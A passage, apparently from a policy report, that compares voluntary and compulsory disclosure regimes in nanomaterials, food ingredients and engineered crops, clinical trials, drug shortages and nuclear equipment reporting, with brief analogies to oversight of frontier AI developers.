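| EPA programme, basic tier | 2008–2009 | No | 31 companies and associations, 132 materials |
| EPA programme, in-depth tier | 2008–2009 | No | 4 companies by December 2008 |
| French register | Since 2013 | Yes | More than 3,000 declarations in the first year |
| American rule | Since August 2017 | Yes | EPA expected 2,681 respondents |

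The counts are not strictly comparable, because the French register includes distributors and the American estimate includes companies that only process nanomaterials. But the gap is far too large for these differences in coverage to explain.

The first French declarations covered about 500,000 tonnes. Most of this was carbon black, silica and other powders that industry had used for decades in products such as tyres. The government published yearly summaries and shared data with health agencies. But when the French food and environmental safety agency, ANSES, reviewed the register in 2020, it found that much of the information on the particles was missing or of poor quality, which limited its use for assessing risk. The law made companies report, but the quality of the reports depended on the underlying measurements, and the authorities had not checked the reports closely enough.

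Denmark and Belgium set up their own registers. The European Commission considered one for the whole EU but chose a public information website instead.

The American results are harder for outsiders to judge. EPA said in the final rule that it would not publish an inventory of the reported materials and would release only non-confidential information, through its chemicals database. It wanted the reports to decide, for each material, whether to ask for more data or impose controls. Companies can mark their reports as confidential, much as they could under the voluntary programme, so the public may still not learn which nanomaterials are on the market.

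## Food: two voluntary reviews at one American agency

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) invites companies to consult it before they sell new food ingredients or genetically engineered crops. Ingredient makers often skip this review, while crop developers almost never do. In 2001 FDA proposed making the crop review compulsory, but it never finished the rule. In August 2026 it proposed the same for ingredients, and that proposal was still open for public comment in early December.

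### How a company clears its own ingredient

Since 1958 American law has required FDA approval for new food additives. Congress exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). People first understood the exemption to cover common ingredients such as vinegar and flour, according to Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026), but companies came to use it for new ingredients.

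Suppose a company wants to put a new plant protein in snack bars. It collects the published toxicity studies, estimates how much of the protein people would eat, and asks experts, whom it may choose and pay itself, whether that amount is safe. If they say it is, the company can start selling the bars without telling FDA about the conclusion or sending it the file. The safety standard is the same as for an additive, a reasonable certainty of no harm, and the data needed to establish safety must be public.

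In 1997 FDA proposed a voluntary notice to replace a petition process so slow that it put companies off. A company sends FDA its reasoning for concluding that a substance is generally recognized as safe, and FDA answers that it has no questions or that the notice gives an insufficient basis for the conclusion. The company can also ask FDA to stop evaluating. By March 2025 FDA had finished with 1,215 notices, according to its *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the economic analysis that accompanies the 2026 proposal. It had no questions about 961, stopped evaluating 231 at the company's request, and found 23 insufficient.

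A company that expects a bad answer can therefore withdraw its notice, and some of these products stayed on the market after the withdrawal. Even the companies that wrote to FDA had rarely sought an independent opinion. Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 notices in a 2013 study and found that every safety assessment came from an employee of the manufacturer, an employee of a consulting firm it had hired, or a panel picked by the manufacturer or the firm.

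### Counting what FDA never heard about

In February 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that FDA generally had no information about the decisions that companies kept to themselves. It recommended that FDA require companies to report basic facts about each decision, such as the substance's identity and intended uses.

In *Navigating the U.S. Food Additive Regulatory Program* (2011), Neltner and colleagues used public records and interviews with industry to estimate that human food contained about 1,000 undisclosed substances. In 2014 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, identified 275 chemicals that 56 companies appeared to be selling on the basis of undisclosed decisions.

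FDA now treats 1,000 undisclosed substances as a minimum, assumes a maximum of 3,000 and uses the midpoint of 2,000. Companies have filed 1,309 notices since 1998, so at the midpoint they would have notified FDA of about 40% of the total. That share would be 57% at the minimum and 30% at the maximum, but the analysis gives no source for the maximum. It also leaves out 1,740 flavourings that a trade association's expert panel has cleared. Adding them would cut the 40% to about a quarter, though FDA already lists most of the flavourings the panel has evaluated.

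In *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (Final Rule)* (2016), FDA judged that the notice procedure gave companies "a strong incentive" to take part. But a notice takes an estimated 180 hours to prepare, and FDA publishes it. In return the company gets a letter that is not an approval and that FDA can later rescind. Companies could claim the same exemption for many packaging materials, but they generally prefer a separate FDA notification because it gives them exclusive rights in the market.

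Customers don't push companies to disclose either. Buyers create that pressure only when they treat a company's silence as a warning sign, but FDA's economists write that shoppers assume the substances in their food are safe.

### Why the scheme stayed voluntary until 2026

FDA ran the scheme for 18 years under a proposed rule. It finished the rule in August 2016 only because it had settled a 2014 lawsuit by the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, according to National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Rule on Food Ingredients* (2016). The final rule kept notices voluntary, although GAO had recommended six years earlier that FDA make them mandatory. FDA agreed in the rule that it lacked "express statutory authority" to require notices, but left open the possibility that it could lawfully require them anyway.

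The Center for Food Safety and others sued again in 2017, arguing that FDA had handed its job to the companies it regulated. A federal court in New York ruled for FDA in 2021. By then, official reports had described the missing notices for more than a decade, and neither FDA nor a court had acted on them.

On 10 March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the new health secretary and leader of the "Make America Healthy Again" movement, told FDA to explore ending the practice. In a press release from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), he said that manufacturers had "exploited a loophole". The proposal followed 17 months later.

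### What the proposal would require

Companies would have to notify FDA of most GRAS conclusions, for both human and animal food. For ingredients already on sale, they would have a year to send a short filing without the safety data. They could sell without waiting for an answer, so the rule would make disclosure mandatory, but not approval. The requirement would be mild, because a company that failed to notify could keep selling, and FDA would only take the failure into account when deciding which substances to review first, according to Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026).

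The agency's main reason is non-participation. FDA writes that because companies can stay silent, it "does not have a complete picture" of the substances entering the food supply and may learn of an unsafe one only after people fall ill. As with the American rule on nanomaterials, this official statement supports the weak claim.

FDA could also point to an accident. In 2022 the meal company Daily Harvest recalled a lentil dish after roughly 400 reports of illness, and the company's own investigation identified an ingredient called tara flour as a possible cause. Bill Marler, a lawyer for many of the victims, writes that nearly 40 of his clients lost their gallbladders (Marler 2026). FDA says it has found no evidence that tara flour caused the outbreak. But the case led it to examine the ingredient, and in 2024 it concluded that tara flour did not qualify as GRAS.

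Compulsory notice might not have helped. FDA asked for records showing that Daily Harvest had reached a GRAS conclusion about tara flour and received none, so the company may have had no decision to report. Marler supports the proposal but points out that the dish would still have gone on sale under it. He expects companies would have no duty to notify before 2029, because they would have 18 months to comply after the rule took effect.

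### Industry's objections, and the critics on the other side

Harrison and Smith (2026), in *FDA's Proposed Mandatory GRAS Rule*, set out the case against it. They are lawyers at Venable, a firm that advises food companies, and their objections include these:

- Congress has required notices for new packaging materials and new dietary ingredients but never for GRAS substances. FDA relies on its general power to make rules for the "efficient enforcement" of the food law. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers.
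- Careful companies will file, while those with the weakest evidence have every reason to keep quiet, because FDA must first discover a silent company before it can move it up the queue.
- FDA has lost staff and expects more than 2,500 short filings on existing ingredients. It has averaged about 75 full notices a year.
- The text does not make clear whether the ingredient maker, the importer or the food company has to file.

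The second objection is the most damaging to this proposal, but it is at least as good a reason for a stiffer penalty as for having no rule. Companies have also argued, mainly when fighting a state bill, that disclosure would reveal confidential information. That argument is weak here, because a company that relies on secret data to show that an ingredient is safe does not meet the legal test for the exemption.

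Consumer groups think the rule requires too little. Consumer Reports' *A Regulatory Mirage* criticises it for not requiring safety evidence for substances already on sale. The Center for Science in the Public Interest wants FDA to review every new food chemical before sale, which would amount to an approval regime. The supplement industry's trade group prefers a registry that would let companies make their own decisions, according to Nutrition Insight's *US industry and advocates split on GRAS reform as Democrats win Congress* (2026).

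The federal proposal has already helped to stop a tougher state law. New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the sale of food containing an undisclosed GRAS substance until a report on it appeared in a public database. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *NY Governor Vetoes State’s Food Safety And Chemical Disclosure Act* (2026) lists her four reasons: FDA's existing proposal for mandatory filings, the federal government's traditional role, the cost to the state, and a separate ban on a flour treatment that most pizza and bagel makers use. A similar disclosure bill in New Jersey returned in February.

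Representative Frank Pallone has a reform bill in Congress, which he would have to reintroduce in January. Kyle Diamantas, FDA's acting commissioner, reportedly said in October that the agency would need Congress to act. Food retailers also want Congress to act, and their association asked for a single national standard to avoid a "state-by-state patchwork" (Ohlemeier, 2026, *FMI Statement on FDA’s Proposed Rule on GRAS Food Safety Process*).

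### Crops that nearly every developer submits

FDA decided in 1992 to treat food from genetically engineered crops much like other food and to invite developers to consult it before selling. Under the procedure it later set out, a developer meets FDA's scientists early, compares the new crop's nutrients, toxins and allergens with those of its conventional parent, and submits a summary. When the scientists are satisfied, FDA writes that it has no further questions. The developer remains legally responsible for the food's safety.

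FDA has completed well over a hundred of these consultations. By its account, when it proposed to make them compulsory, developers had consulted it about every such crop then on the American market.

The Clinton administration announced that plan on 3 May 2000, and FDA published the proposal on 18 January 2001. Developers would have had to notify the agency at least 120 days before selling. FDA expected the technology to spread to more developers, some of whom might not know about the consultation or bother with it, and to produce more complicated changes in plants. It did not accuse anyone of refusing to consult. People at public meetings in 1999 had asked for stricter oversight, and the main industry groups broadly supported a compulsory notice, which they hoped would reassure consumers.

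In September 2000, between the announcement and the proposal, campaigners found StarLink maize in taco shells, though regulators had cleared it only for animal feed. Companies recalled some 300 products. The plan was already four months old, and poor separation of grain had caused the contamination, which a notice to FDA would not have prevented.

George W. Bush took office two days after FDA published the proposal. By 2003 the agency had set the proposal aside, largely because developers were consulting anyway, and it has never issued a final rule. When FDA published guidance on genome-edited crops in 2024, it kept the process voluntary.

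### Does participation explain the difference?

| | New food ingredients | Genetically engineered crops |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review since | 1998 | 1990s |
| Participation | About 40%, on FDA's rough estimate | Nearly complete |
| Companies involved | About 1,700, on FDA's estimate | A few dozen at most |
| Other compulsory federal reviews | Usually none | Agriculture Department, and EPA for crops that make their own pesticide |
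| FDA proposed a mandate | 2026 | 2001 |
| Result by December 2026 | Open for comment | Abandoned |

Trade is probably the most important other difference between the two cases. Grain from thousands of farms mixes in the same silos and ships, so one unapproved variety can disrupt a whole country's exports. A new thickener in a snack bar poses no such risk to the bar's competitors. In 2006 traces of an unapproved Bayer rice turned up in the American crop. Japan stopped buying American long-grain rice, the EU demanded tests, and Bayer later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. A seed company that skipped FDA's review would have trouble finding anyone to handle grain grown from its seed.

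Crop developers were also few and easy to see. They had to deal with the Agriculture Department before planting widely, so FDA could tell which of them had not consulted it. Protesters were watching them too, while hardly anyone watched the makers of thickeners. Frontier AI developers are more like the seed companies in being few and easy to see, but no foreign buyer rejects an AI model because CAISI has not tested it.

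Participation was high because these pressures made developers consult, and the consultations left FDA with little reason to finish its rule. The 2026 proposal reflects the same reasoning, since it exempts substances that FDA has already reviewed through biotechnology consultations.

Legal authority is a poorer explanation. Both proposals relied on the same food law and on FDA's general power to make rules under it. Courts have become less receptive to such claims of authority since 2001, yet FDA is now trying to require a notice that it said in 2016 it had no express power to demand.

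The ingredient case supports the strong claim better than any of the AI cases. If companies had reported nearly every decision, a compulsory notice would have added little, and Kennedy would have had a much smaller loophole to attack. But low participation did not bring a mandate by itself. FDA made the voluntary scheme permanent six years after GAO described the problem, and moved toward a mandate only when Kennedy, a health secretary with a political movement behind him, told it to. In the crop case, by contrast, FDA proposed a mandate while participation was nearly complete, because it doubted that future developers would participate as existing ones did.

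## Medicines: trial registration and shortage warnings

The FDA lets food companies clear their own ingredients, but nobody can sell a new medicine in the United States without its approval. Even so, drug companies used to be able to withhold the results of trials that went badly, and most could stop making a drug without warning anyone. Congress has since required companies to disclose both, with mixed success.

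### Five studies, one published

Suppose a company runs five trials of a drug that does nothing, each with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on a placebo. In one trial, by luck, 60 patients improve on the drug and 50 on the placebo. In the other four combined, 190 of 400 improve on the drug and 200 of 400 on the placebo. Across all five, half of each group improved. If the company publishes only the first trial, doctors will think the drug helps one patient in ten.

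On 2 June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) for fraud over its antidepressant paroxetine, sold in the United States as Paxil. The FDA had not approved the drug for children, but doctors could legally prescribe it to them. The suit claimed that GSK had run at least five studies in children and adolescents but published only one, according to CNN/Money (2004). The unpublished data allegedly showed that paroxetine worked no better than a placebo in young people and might increase the risk of suicidal thoughts in some of them. California Healthline's *New York Attorney General Files Suit Against GlaxoSmithKline* reports that no earlier suit had argued that suppressing negative trial results was illegal.

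GSK called the charges "unfounded" and settled that August, saying it wanted to avoid a long and costly court case, according to Fox News' *GlaxoSmithKline Settles Paxil-Related Suit*. It paid $2.5 million, about three hours' worth of its 2002 earnings, which were more than $6.9 billion according to the New York Attorney General's complaint.

The other term of the settlement, which took more control from GSK, required it to post summaries of all its studies since December 2000 on a public website. The Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies* described GSK as the first major drug maker to agree to this. No federal law yet required such disclosure of any company, and a state official had obtained it using a general law against fraud. Researchers later used GSK's data to report that its diabetes drug Avandia increased the risk of heart attack, as Public Citizen's *A Policy Study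 of Clinical Trial Registries and Results Databases* recounts.

### The law of 1997

Federal law did require companies to register some trials by announcing them in a public database. Registration doesn't reveal results, but it lets outsiders find out that a trial exists and ask what became of it.

The 1997 law covered only trials that tested whether a treatment works against a "serious or life-threatening" condition and that were run under FDA's permission to test an experimental drug on people. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but FDA published its guidance for companies only in March 2002. The law set no fine for companies that ignored it.

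Between May and July 2004, FDA found that drug companies had registered 66% of the trials the law covered, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, had registered 95% of those it paid for. The National Cancer Institute published these figures in *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*.

Companies that registered could also say very little. They had to name the treatment, but the law did not specify how precisely, so some wrote only "investigational drug". In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 records gave no specific name.

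### What the journals did

In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents leading medical journals, announced that its members would stop considering unregistered trials for publication. Any trial starting on or after 1 July 2005 had to be publicly registered before it enrolled its first patient. Researchers with trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register them.

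Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, compared the registry's records on 20 May and 11 October. In less than five months the total had risen by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. Most of these were interventional trials, in which researchers assign patients a treatment instead of only observing them:

| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 | Change |
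|---|---|---|---|
| NIH and other federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | +13% |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | +129% |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | nearly 18 times as many |
| All interventional trials | 11,025 | 19,355 | +76% |

The number of companies registering trials rose from 328 to 575, and by October all 20 of the drug companies with the largest American sales were registering them. The editors' rule also reached trials outside FDA's system for experimental drugs, which the 1997 law could not have required companies to register. These made up 45% of the interventional trials that companies added, up from 4% in May. Merck cut its vague entries to one in 184 records.

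Part of the surge from universities probably came from a change in the registry's rules. Until October 2004 it had accepted only federally funded trials and those run under FDA's permission, according to the National Library of Medicine, which operates it. In January 2005, a few months after GSK's settlement, drug industry associations had also encouraged their members to register. But weekly registrations spiked just before and after 13 September, a date that only the editors had set. In 2006 Zarin said that weekly registrations were still four times their earlier rate, as quoted in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*.

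### Why the editors succeeded

Drug companies want their successful trials published in respected journals, where doctors will read them, and academic researchers need publications for their careers. The editors could therefore withhold publication, which nearly everyone running a trial wanted.

They also asked at the right time, before the first patient enrols, when a company doesn't yet know whether the result will be good and so has no bad news to hide. To be able to publish the trials that succeed, it has to register the ones that fail as well.

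The editors could check whether a trial was registered, because the registry was public and looking one up took a few minutes. There is no such public list of the AI models that CAISI has reviewed.

The editors' deadline came about a year after their announcement, whereas seven years after the 1997 law companies were still not registering a third of the trials it covered. So a private gatekeeper can raise participation faster than a law, at least when it controls something companies want and can see who has complied.

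The editors got less than they asked for, though. Their policy required each registration to include the trial's primary outcome measure, the result that researchers decide in advance will count most. If that measure isn't registered, a company can wait for the data and then emphasise whichever result looks best. Companies could leave the field blank in the registry, and did so for 24% of the interventional trials they added that summer. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. Zarin and colleagues concluded that registering a trial was not, by itself, a good sign that a company was following the policy.

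The editors' threat to reject a paper also had no effect on a company that preferred not to publish, such as one whose trial had failed.

### A duty to report results

Congress took up that problem in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Hidden results explain the law better than low registration does, because the registry had grown to more than 40,000 trials by then. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) had cited the paroxetine case and criticism of Merck and Pfizer for withholding evidence that some of their painkillers, including Merck's Vioxx, increased the risk of heart disease.

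The act covers most trials of FDA-regulated medicines and devices, apart from the earliest-stage ones. The organisation responsible for a trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and generally must post summary results within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The maximum fine was originally $10,000 a day.

People disagreed for years about which trials the law covered, until a rule published in 2016 settled the question. The rule took effect in January 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018, more than a decade after Congress passed the law.

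In 2020 DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre measured compliance with the rule in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. They downloaded the whole registry, applied the rule's definitions to each trial and left out the doubtful cases. By 16 September 2019, 4,209 trials had passed their reporting deadline. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% in total, and the share reported on time had not improved since July 2018.

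After adjusting for other differences between trials, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. US government-sponsored trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported.

FDA (2026) reported in an April press release that it had found no results for 29.6% of the studies that the law very probably covers. That is a little better than the 36.2% in the 2019 data, though the two counts used different methods. On 30 March the agency had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking for their "voluntary compliance" with the 18-year-old law.

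FDA commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, grant that a few sponsors may do this but blame most unreported results on missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who should report. Government agencies have no share price to protect and also have a poor reporting record, which supports this explanation, though doctors don't see the missing results whatever the cause.

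### The fine that nobody has paid

Before it can fine anyone, FDA goes through several steps, which Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) sets out:

1. FDA sends a preliminary notice and allows 30 days for a correction.
2. If the data are still missing, it publishes a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days.
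3. It then decides whether to seek a penalty of up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 for each further day.

FDA rarely goes beyond the first step. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to Wicks and Clissold. At that rate, it would need more than 160 years to send a preliminary notice for every trial it wrote about in March. The penalties column in the table of formal notices on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page is empty. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in penalties by September 2019.

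The formal notices appear to work when FDA uses them. Acceleron Pharma, which received the first one in 2021, had published its results in a paywalled journal but added them to the government's website only after FDA threatened a fine, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. By December 2023 the agency had issued five notices and resolved all of them.

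Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, therefore petitioned FDA to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored the formal ones. FDA (2024) agreed that preliminary notices were "very effective" but refused to commit to a number. Its staff have to read confidential files to find out whether the law covers a trial, and they have other violations to pursue. To impose a fine, the agency must prove its case at a hearing and then defend it in up to two appeals. FDA also pointed to more than 430 inspections that had found few breaches. But inspectors mostly visit sponsors that are already dealing with FDA, which are probably more careful than the rest.

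The agency did agree to publish its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. UAEM has since pressed sponsors directly. Its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that compliance among 39 sponsors rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. The analysis had no comparison group, and compliance fell at some sponsors. In October, FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

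NIH could require researchers to report results, as journal editors required them to register trials, because researchers depend on its grants, but it has mostly not done so. GAO cites a 2022 inspector general's report that only about half of NIH-funded trials had submitted results on time in 2019 and 2020, and that NIH's monitoring and enforcement were insufficient. So a gatekeeper raises participation only if researchers expect it to turn them away for not complying. The same is true of a law. FDA has not used its power to fine, which has left about three trials in ten without results, a gap similar to those in voluntary schemes.

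### Warnings of drug shortages

American hospitals and pharmacies ran short of 267 medicines in 2011, up from a record 211 in 2010 (Gaffney, 2012, *2011 Drug Shortages Soar to Record Highs*). The FDA can sometimes prevent a shortage if it hears of the problem early enough. When Hospira warned that its supplies of the anaesthetic propofol would be late, the FDA worked with the only other manufacturer, which increased its output.

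Few companies had to give such a warning. FDA Law Blog's *Executive Order Aims to Cure Drug Shortages* (2011) explains that the duty applied only to the sole maker of a medically necessary drug, and only when that company planned to discontinue it. A company with competitors did not have to report that it was shutting down a factory for repairs. FDA depended on voluntary notices for everything else.

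On 31 October 2011 President Obama signed an order directing FDA to do more about drug shortages. He could not widen drug makers' legal duty to give notice. Instead, the administration wrote to remind them of the existing duty and ask for voluntary notice of other problems, according to BioPharm International's *President Obama Issues Executive Order to Reduce Drug Shortages*. FDA Law Blog doubted that the order would have much effect on its own.

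Within six months, the number of notices had risen sixfold. Margaret Hamburg, then FDA commissioner, said the agency had prevented 128 shortages since the order and that new shortages had fallen to 42, from 90 in the same period a year earlier, according to Drug Store News' *New drug shortages cut in half as industry notifications increase*.

Excluding one firm, FDA probably prevented shortages only slightly faster after the order than before it. According to a note in the White House's later *We Can't Wait Update*, 86 of the shortages prevented in late 2011 involved a single firm. These probably fell after the order, because the White House's *We Can't Wait Update* (2012) had already counted 114 by 21 February, and FDA added only 14 more over the next two months or so. Without the 86, FDA prevented 42 shortages in six months, or seven a month. It had prevented 137 in 2010 and 2011 before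 the order, or about six a month, according to the White House's *Executive Order Reducing Prescription Drug Shortages* (2011).

The rise in notices is still remarkable compared with the poor response to EPA's nanomaterials programme. A drug maker gains by reporting because it may need FDA to approve a new supplier or a repaired factory quickly, and the agency can't hurry until it knows there is a problem. Companies also had reason to expect a law because bills to require notice were already before Congress and FDA was asking for the power to require it.

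### The duty that followed success

Congress passed the law in July 2012, a little over eight months after the order. According to *FDA Acts to Prevent More Drug Shortages*, an FDA consumer article, it extended the duty to all makers of certain medically important drugs, and to interruptions as well as permanent discontinuations. Companies must give six months' notice, or as much as they can if the problem is sudden. In 2020 Congress extended the duty to cover problems with a drug's active ingredient.

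This is weak evidence for the strong claim that refusals cause mandates. Participation had just risen sixfold, and FDA's *Fact Sheet* describes the law as codifying what the president had asked companies to do. As with New York's RAISE Act, cooperation gave legislators a model to copy but did not remove the demand for a law.

The legislative calendar explains the timing better. Every five years Congress has to renew the fees that drug companies pay towards the FDA's reviews. Because the agency depends on the money, the renewal bill almost always passes, and legislators attach other measures to it. The 1997 duty to register trials, the 2007 duty to report results and the 2012 duty to warn of shortages were all parts of such bills.

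A company that breaks the shortage law faces no fine. FDA has to send it a letter, the company has 30 days to reply, and the agency then normally publishes both. Publication may embarrass the company in front of the hospitals that buy from it, but there is no other penalty.

Compliance with shortage reporting is also much harder to measure than compliance with trial reporting. A registered trial has a completion date, so DeVito and colleagues could use the register to count missing results. Nobody has a list of the factory problems that companies should have reported. FDA may learn that a company failed to report a problem only when the drug runs out, and the company can then say that it didn't foresee the problem. The California, New York and Illinois duties to report AI safety incidents have the same weakness, because an unreported incident leaves no gap in a public register.

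New drug shortages fell from 251 in 2011 to 117 in 2012 and 44 in 2013, by FDA's count. But the decline began while notice was still mostly voluntary, and manufacturers had been adding capacity since before the order. Even with penalties for failing to give notice, a warning helps only if another manufacturer has the capacity to make more of the drug.

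## Nuclear power: reactor data, accident notices and peer reviews

Unlike FDA with drug makers' shortage warnings, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear plants, had a second record to check reports against. It could therefore measure how well utilities reported equipment failures to a voluntary database. It twice proposed making this kind of reporting compulsory, but accepted an industry alternative both times. Governments have found it harder to regulate one another. They adopted a general duty to warn of nuclear accidents only after Chernobyl, and they did not make international safety reviews compulsory even after Fukushima.

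### A database of broken parts

In the early 1970s the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, developed the Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System to pool records of failed equipment. If a type of valve fails once in ten years at each plant, the operators of a single plant can't tell whether the design is bad or the failure was chance, but the pooled records of sixty plants would show six failures a year.

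The system opened in July 1974. A utility described each safety-related component in its plant, as many as 6,000, and then reported any failures. The NRC (1980) put the cost of describing the components at $75,000 to $200,000 per plant, and of reporting failures at up to $50,000 a year.

Utilities also had to report many events to the NRC as a condition of their licences, from excessive releases of radiation to faulty valves. They filed about 3,000 of these reports in 1977. Some failures belonged in both systems, so NRC staff could check whether a utility had also entered a failure from the compulsory reports in the database.

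GAO's *Reporting Unscheduled Events at Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (1979) found that utilities had enrolled 55 of the 58 eligible plants, or 95%, but had reported only about 20% of the failures they should have and described only about 65% of their safety-related systems. The NRC thought some utilities made little effort because the data would mainly improve the design of future plants, which those utilities did not plan to build. The database also did not yet help anyone with maintenance or spare parts.

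### Three Mile Island and the threat of a rule

President Carter asked the NRC to make the database compulsory in April 1977. The commission was not convinced, and GAO also doubted that the NRC could justify a mandate, given the cost, the limited safety benefit and the overlap with event reports. GAO still wanted the NRC to start a rulemaking to settle the question in public.

On 28 March 1979, two months after GAO's report, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island's operators. The president's commission on the accident recommended a programme to look for patterns in problems at operating reactors.

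In January 1980 the NRC announced that it intended to make participation compulsory unless the public comments gave it good reason not to. Each utility would have to list its plant's components, at least 3,500 of them by the NRC's estimate, and report each failure within about a month. Under the voluntary system, 11 plants of the same general type had each listed between 1,500 and 4,600 components.

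By then 60 of 62 eligible plants were taking part, and two utilities had declined. Participation had barely changed since GAO's count, so it can't explain why the NRC went from doubting a mandate to planning one. The accident is a much better explanation. But poor participation gave the NRC an argument. In its notice, the NRC mentioned the two refusals and discussed at greater length members that "have not put forth meaningful efforts". This supports the weak claim, although the NRC complained mainly about companies that had joined.

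The NRC received 44 letters, most of them opposed. Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, had taken part since the pilot project and still objected. Its vice-president, Thies (1980), argued that NRC management would pull a system built for engineers into legal and political disputes, and that a statistical database did not need to contain every failure. He suggested rewarding participation instead. Utilities might test equipment less often if they could show from the data that it was reliable, and the industry could require participation for joining its insurance pool for shutdowns.

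Thies was right that a sample can be enough, but only if the missing failures resemble the reported ones. If badly run plants report least, the database makes equipment look more reliable than it is. NRC analysts later made only limited use of the database in their risk studies because they feared this kind of bias.

### The industry takes over the system

In December 1980 the NRC approved a plan to combine the database with the event reports and make the whole system compulsory. The commissioners wanted a proposed rule by 30 June 1981.

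The utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island to evaluate their plants and spread good practice. When NRC staff asked in June 1980 whether INPO could take charge of the database, INPO replied that it was still hiring and could not say when it would be ready. On 8 June 1981, three weeks before the rule was due, INPO's board decided to manage and fund the system. INPO would also check how well each utility reported as part of its plant evaluations.

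INPO cited its own use of the data as its reason for taking on the job, which a year of hiring had made feasible. But the timing suggests that the planned rule also mattered. Michelson's *Integrated Operational Experience Reporting System* (1981), a draft paper from the NRC office that analysed operating data, recommended deferring the rule and resuming work on it if the data did not arrive. The NRC deferred it that October.

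In July 1983 the NRC went ahead with the other half of the plan, a rule on event reports. Until then, each plant's licence had determined what it had to report, and newer licences were stricter. In 1977 utilities filed an average of 29 reports for each plant licensed before 1970 and 99 for each plant licensed in 1976, so the newest plants could look the most accident-prone. From January 1984 every plant had to report the same kinds of significant event, including unplanned reactor shutdowns, within 30 days. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) removed events of little safety significance from the requirement.

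The 1983 rule also stopped requiring event reports on many minor failures, on the understanding that utilities would enter them in INPO's database. In its notice (Heltemes, *Federal Register Notice Publication*, 1983), the NRC warned that if the database did not reach a satisfactory level in a reasonable time, "additional rulemaking may become necessary". The threat therefore remained after the NRC dropped the proposal, as it should under the models of background threat.

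### What the threat achieved

Stello (1988), in *Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System*, reported to the commissioners that utilities had filed about 500 new and revised failure reports a quarter in 1982 and about 5,000 a quarter by 1987. Delays of more than a year had been common, but the median was by then about 90 days. Every commercial plant of the standard American type had submitted engineering data.

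Each quarter NRC staff drew 100 failures from the compulsory event reports and searched for them in the database. They found about 65% of the failures from 1985 and 1986, compared with about 20% in the 1970s. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 1983 rule limited event reports to more serious events, which utilities may have recorded more carefully in the database. But INPO got slightly higher results when it checked the database against plants' own maintenance records, so most of the improvement was probably real.

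Reporting then levelled off at about 65%. Plants reported between 21 and 423 failures each for 1986, a gap too wide for differences in equipment alone to explain. NRC analysts studying some key components found the engineering records so unreliable that they had to contact most of the plants individually to correct them. Stello concluded that the quarterly sampling was apparently no longer prompting improvements. He replaced it with checks at selected plants but did not propose a rule.

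### The same bargain in the 1990s

The NRC soon wanted information the database didn't hold. To estimate how likely a pump is to fail to start, engineers divide the number of failures by the number of attempts to start it. Three failures give a probability of 10% if there were 30 attempts, but 0.1% if there were 3,000. The database counted failures adequately but had no good count of attempts, and it lacked running hours and the time that equipment was out of service for maintenance.

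In 1991 and 1992 NRC staff and the industry worked out how to add most of this information, but INPO did not act on their recommendations. Further talks failed to produce a voluntary system, so the staff started work on a rule in the autumn of 1994. The NRC published its proposal, *Reporting Reliability and Availability Information for Risk-significant Systems and Equipment*, in February 1996. It would have required utilities to submit summary data and keep the underlying records for inspectors. Industry representatives worried that the public would misuse the figures, but the NRC thought the public should be able to check data used in regulatory decisions.

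The industry now made better offers. INPO first supplied a sample of data it already collected for a safety indicator. In January 1997, NRC staff found that, with a few exceptions, the data were no use for estimating how often equipment failed. By March the industry had agreed to add attempts and running hours for key components to EPIX, the database that was replacing the old one. The commissioners accepted this in June, and the NRC (1998) withdrew its proposal the next year.

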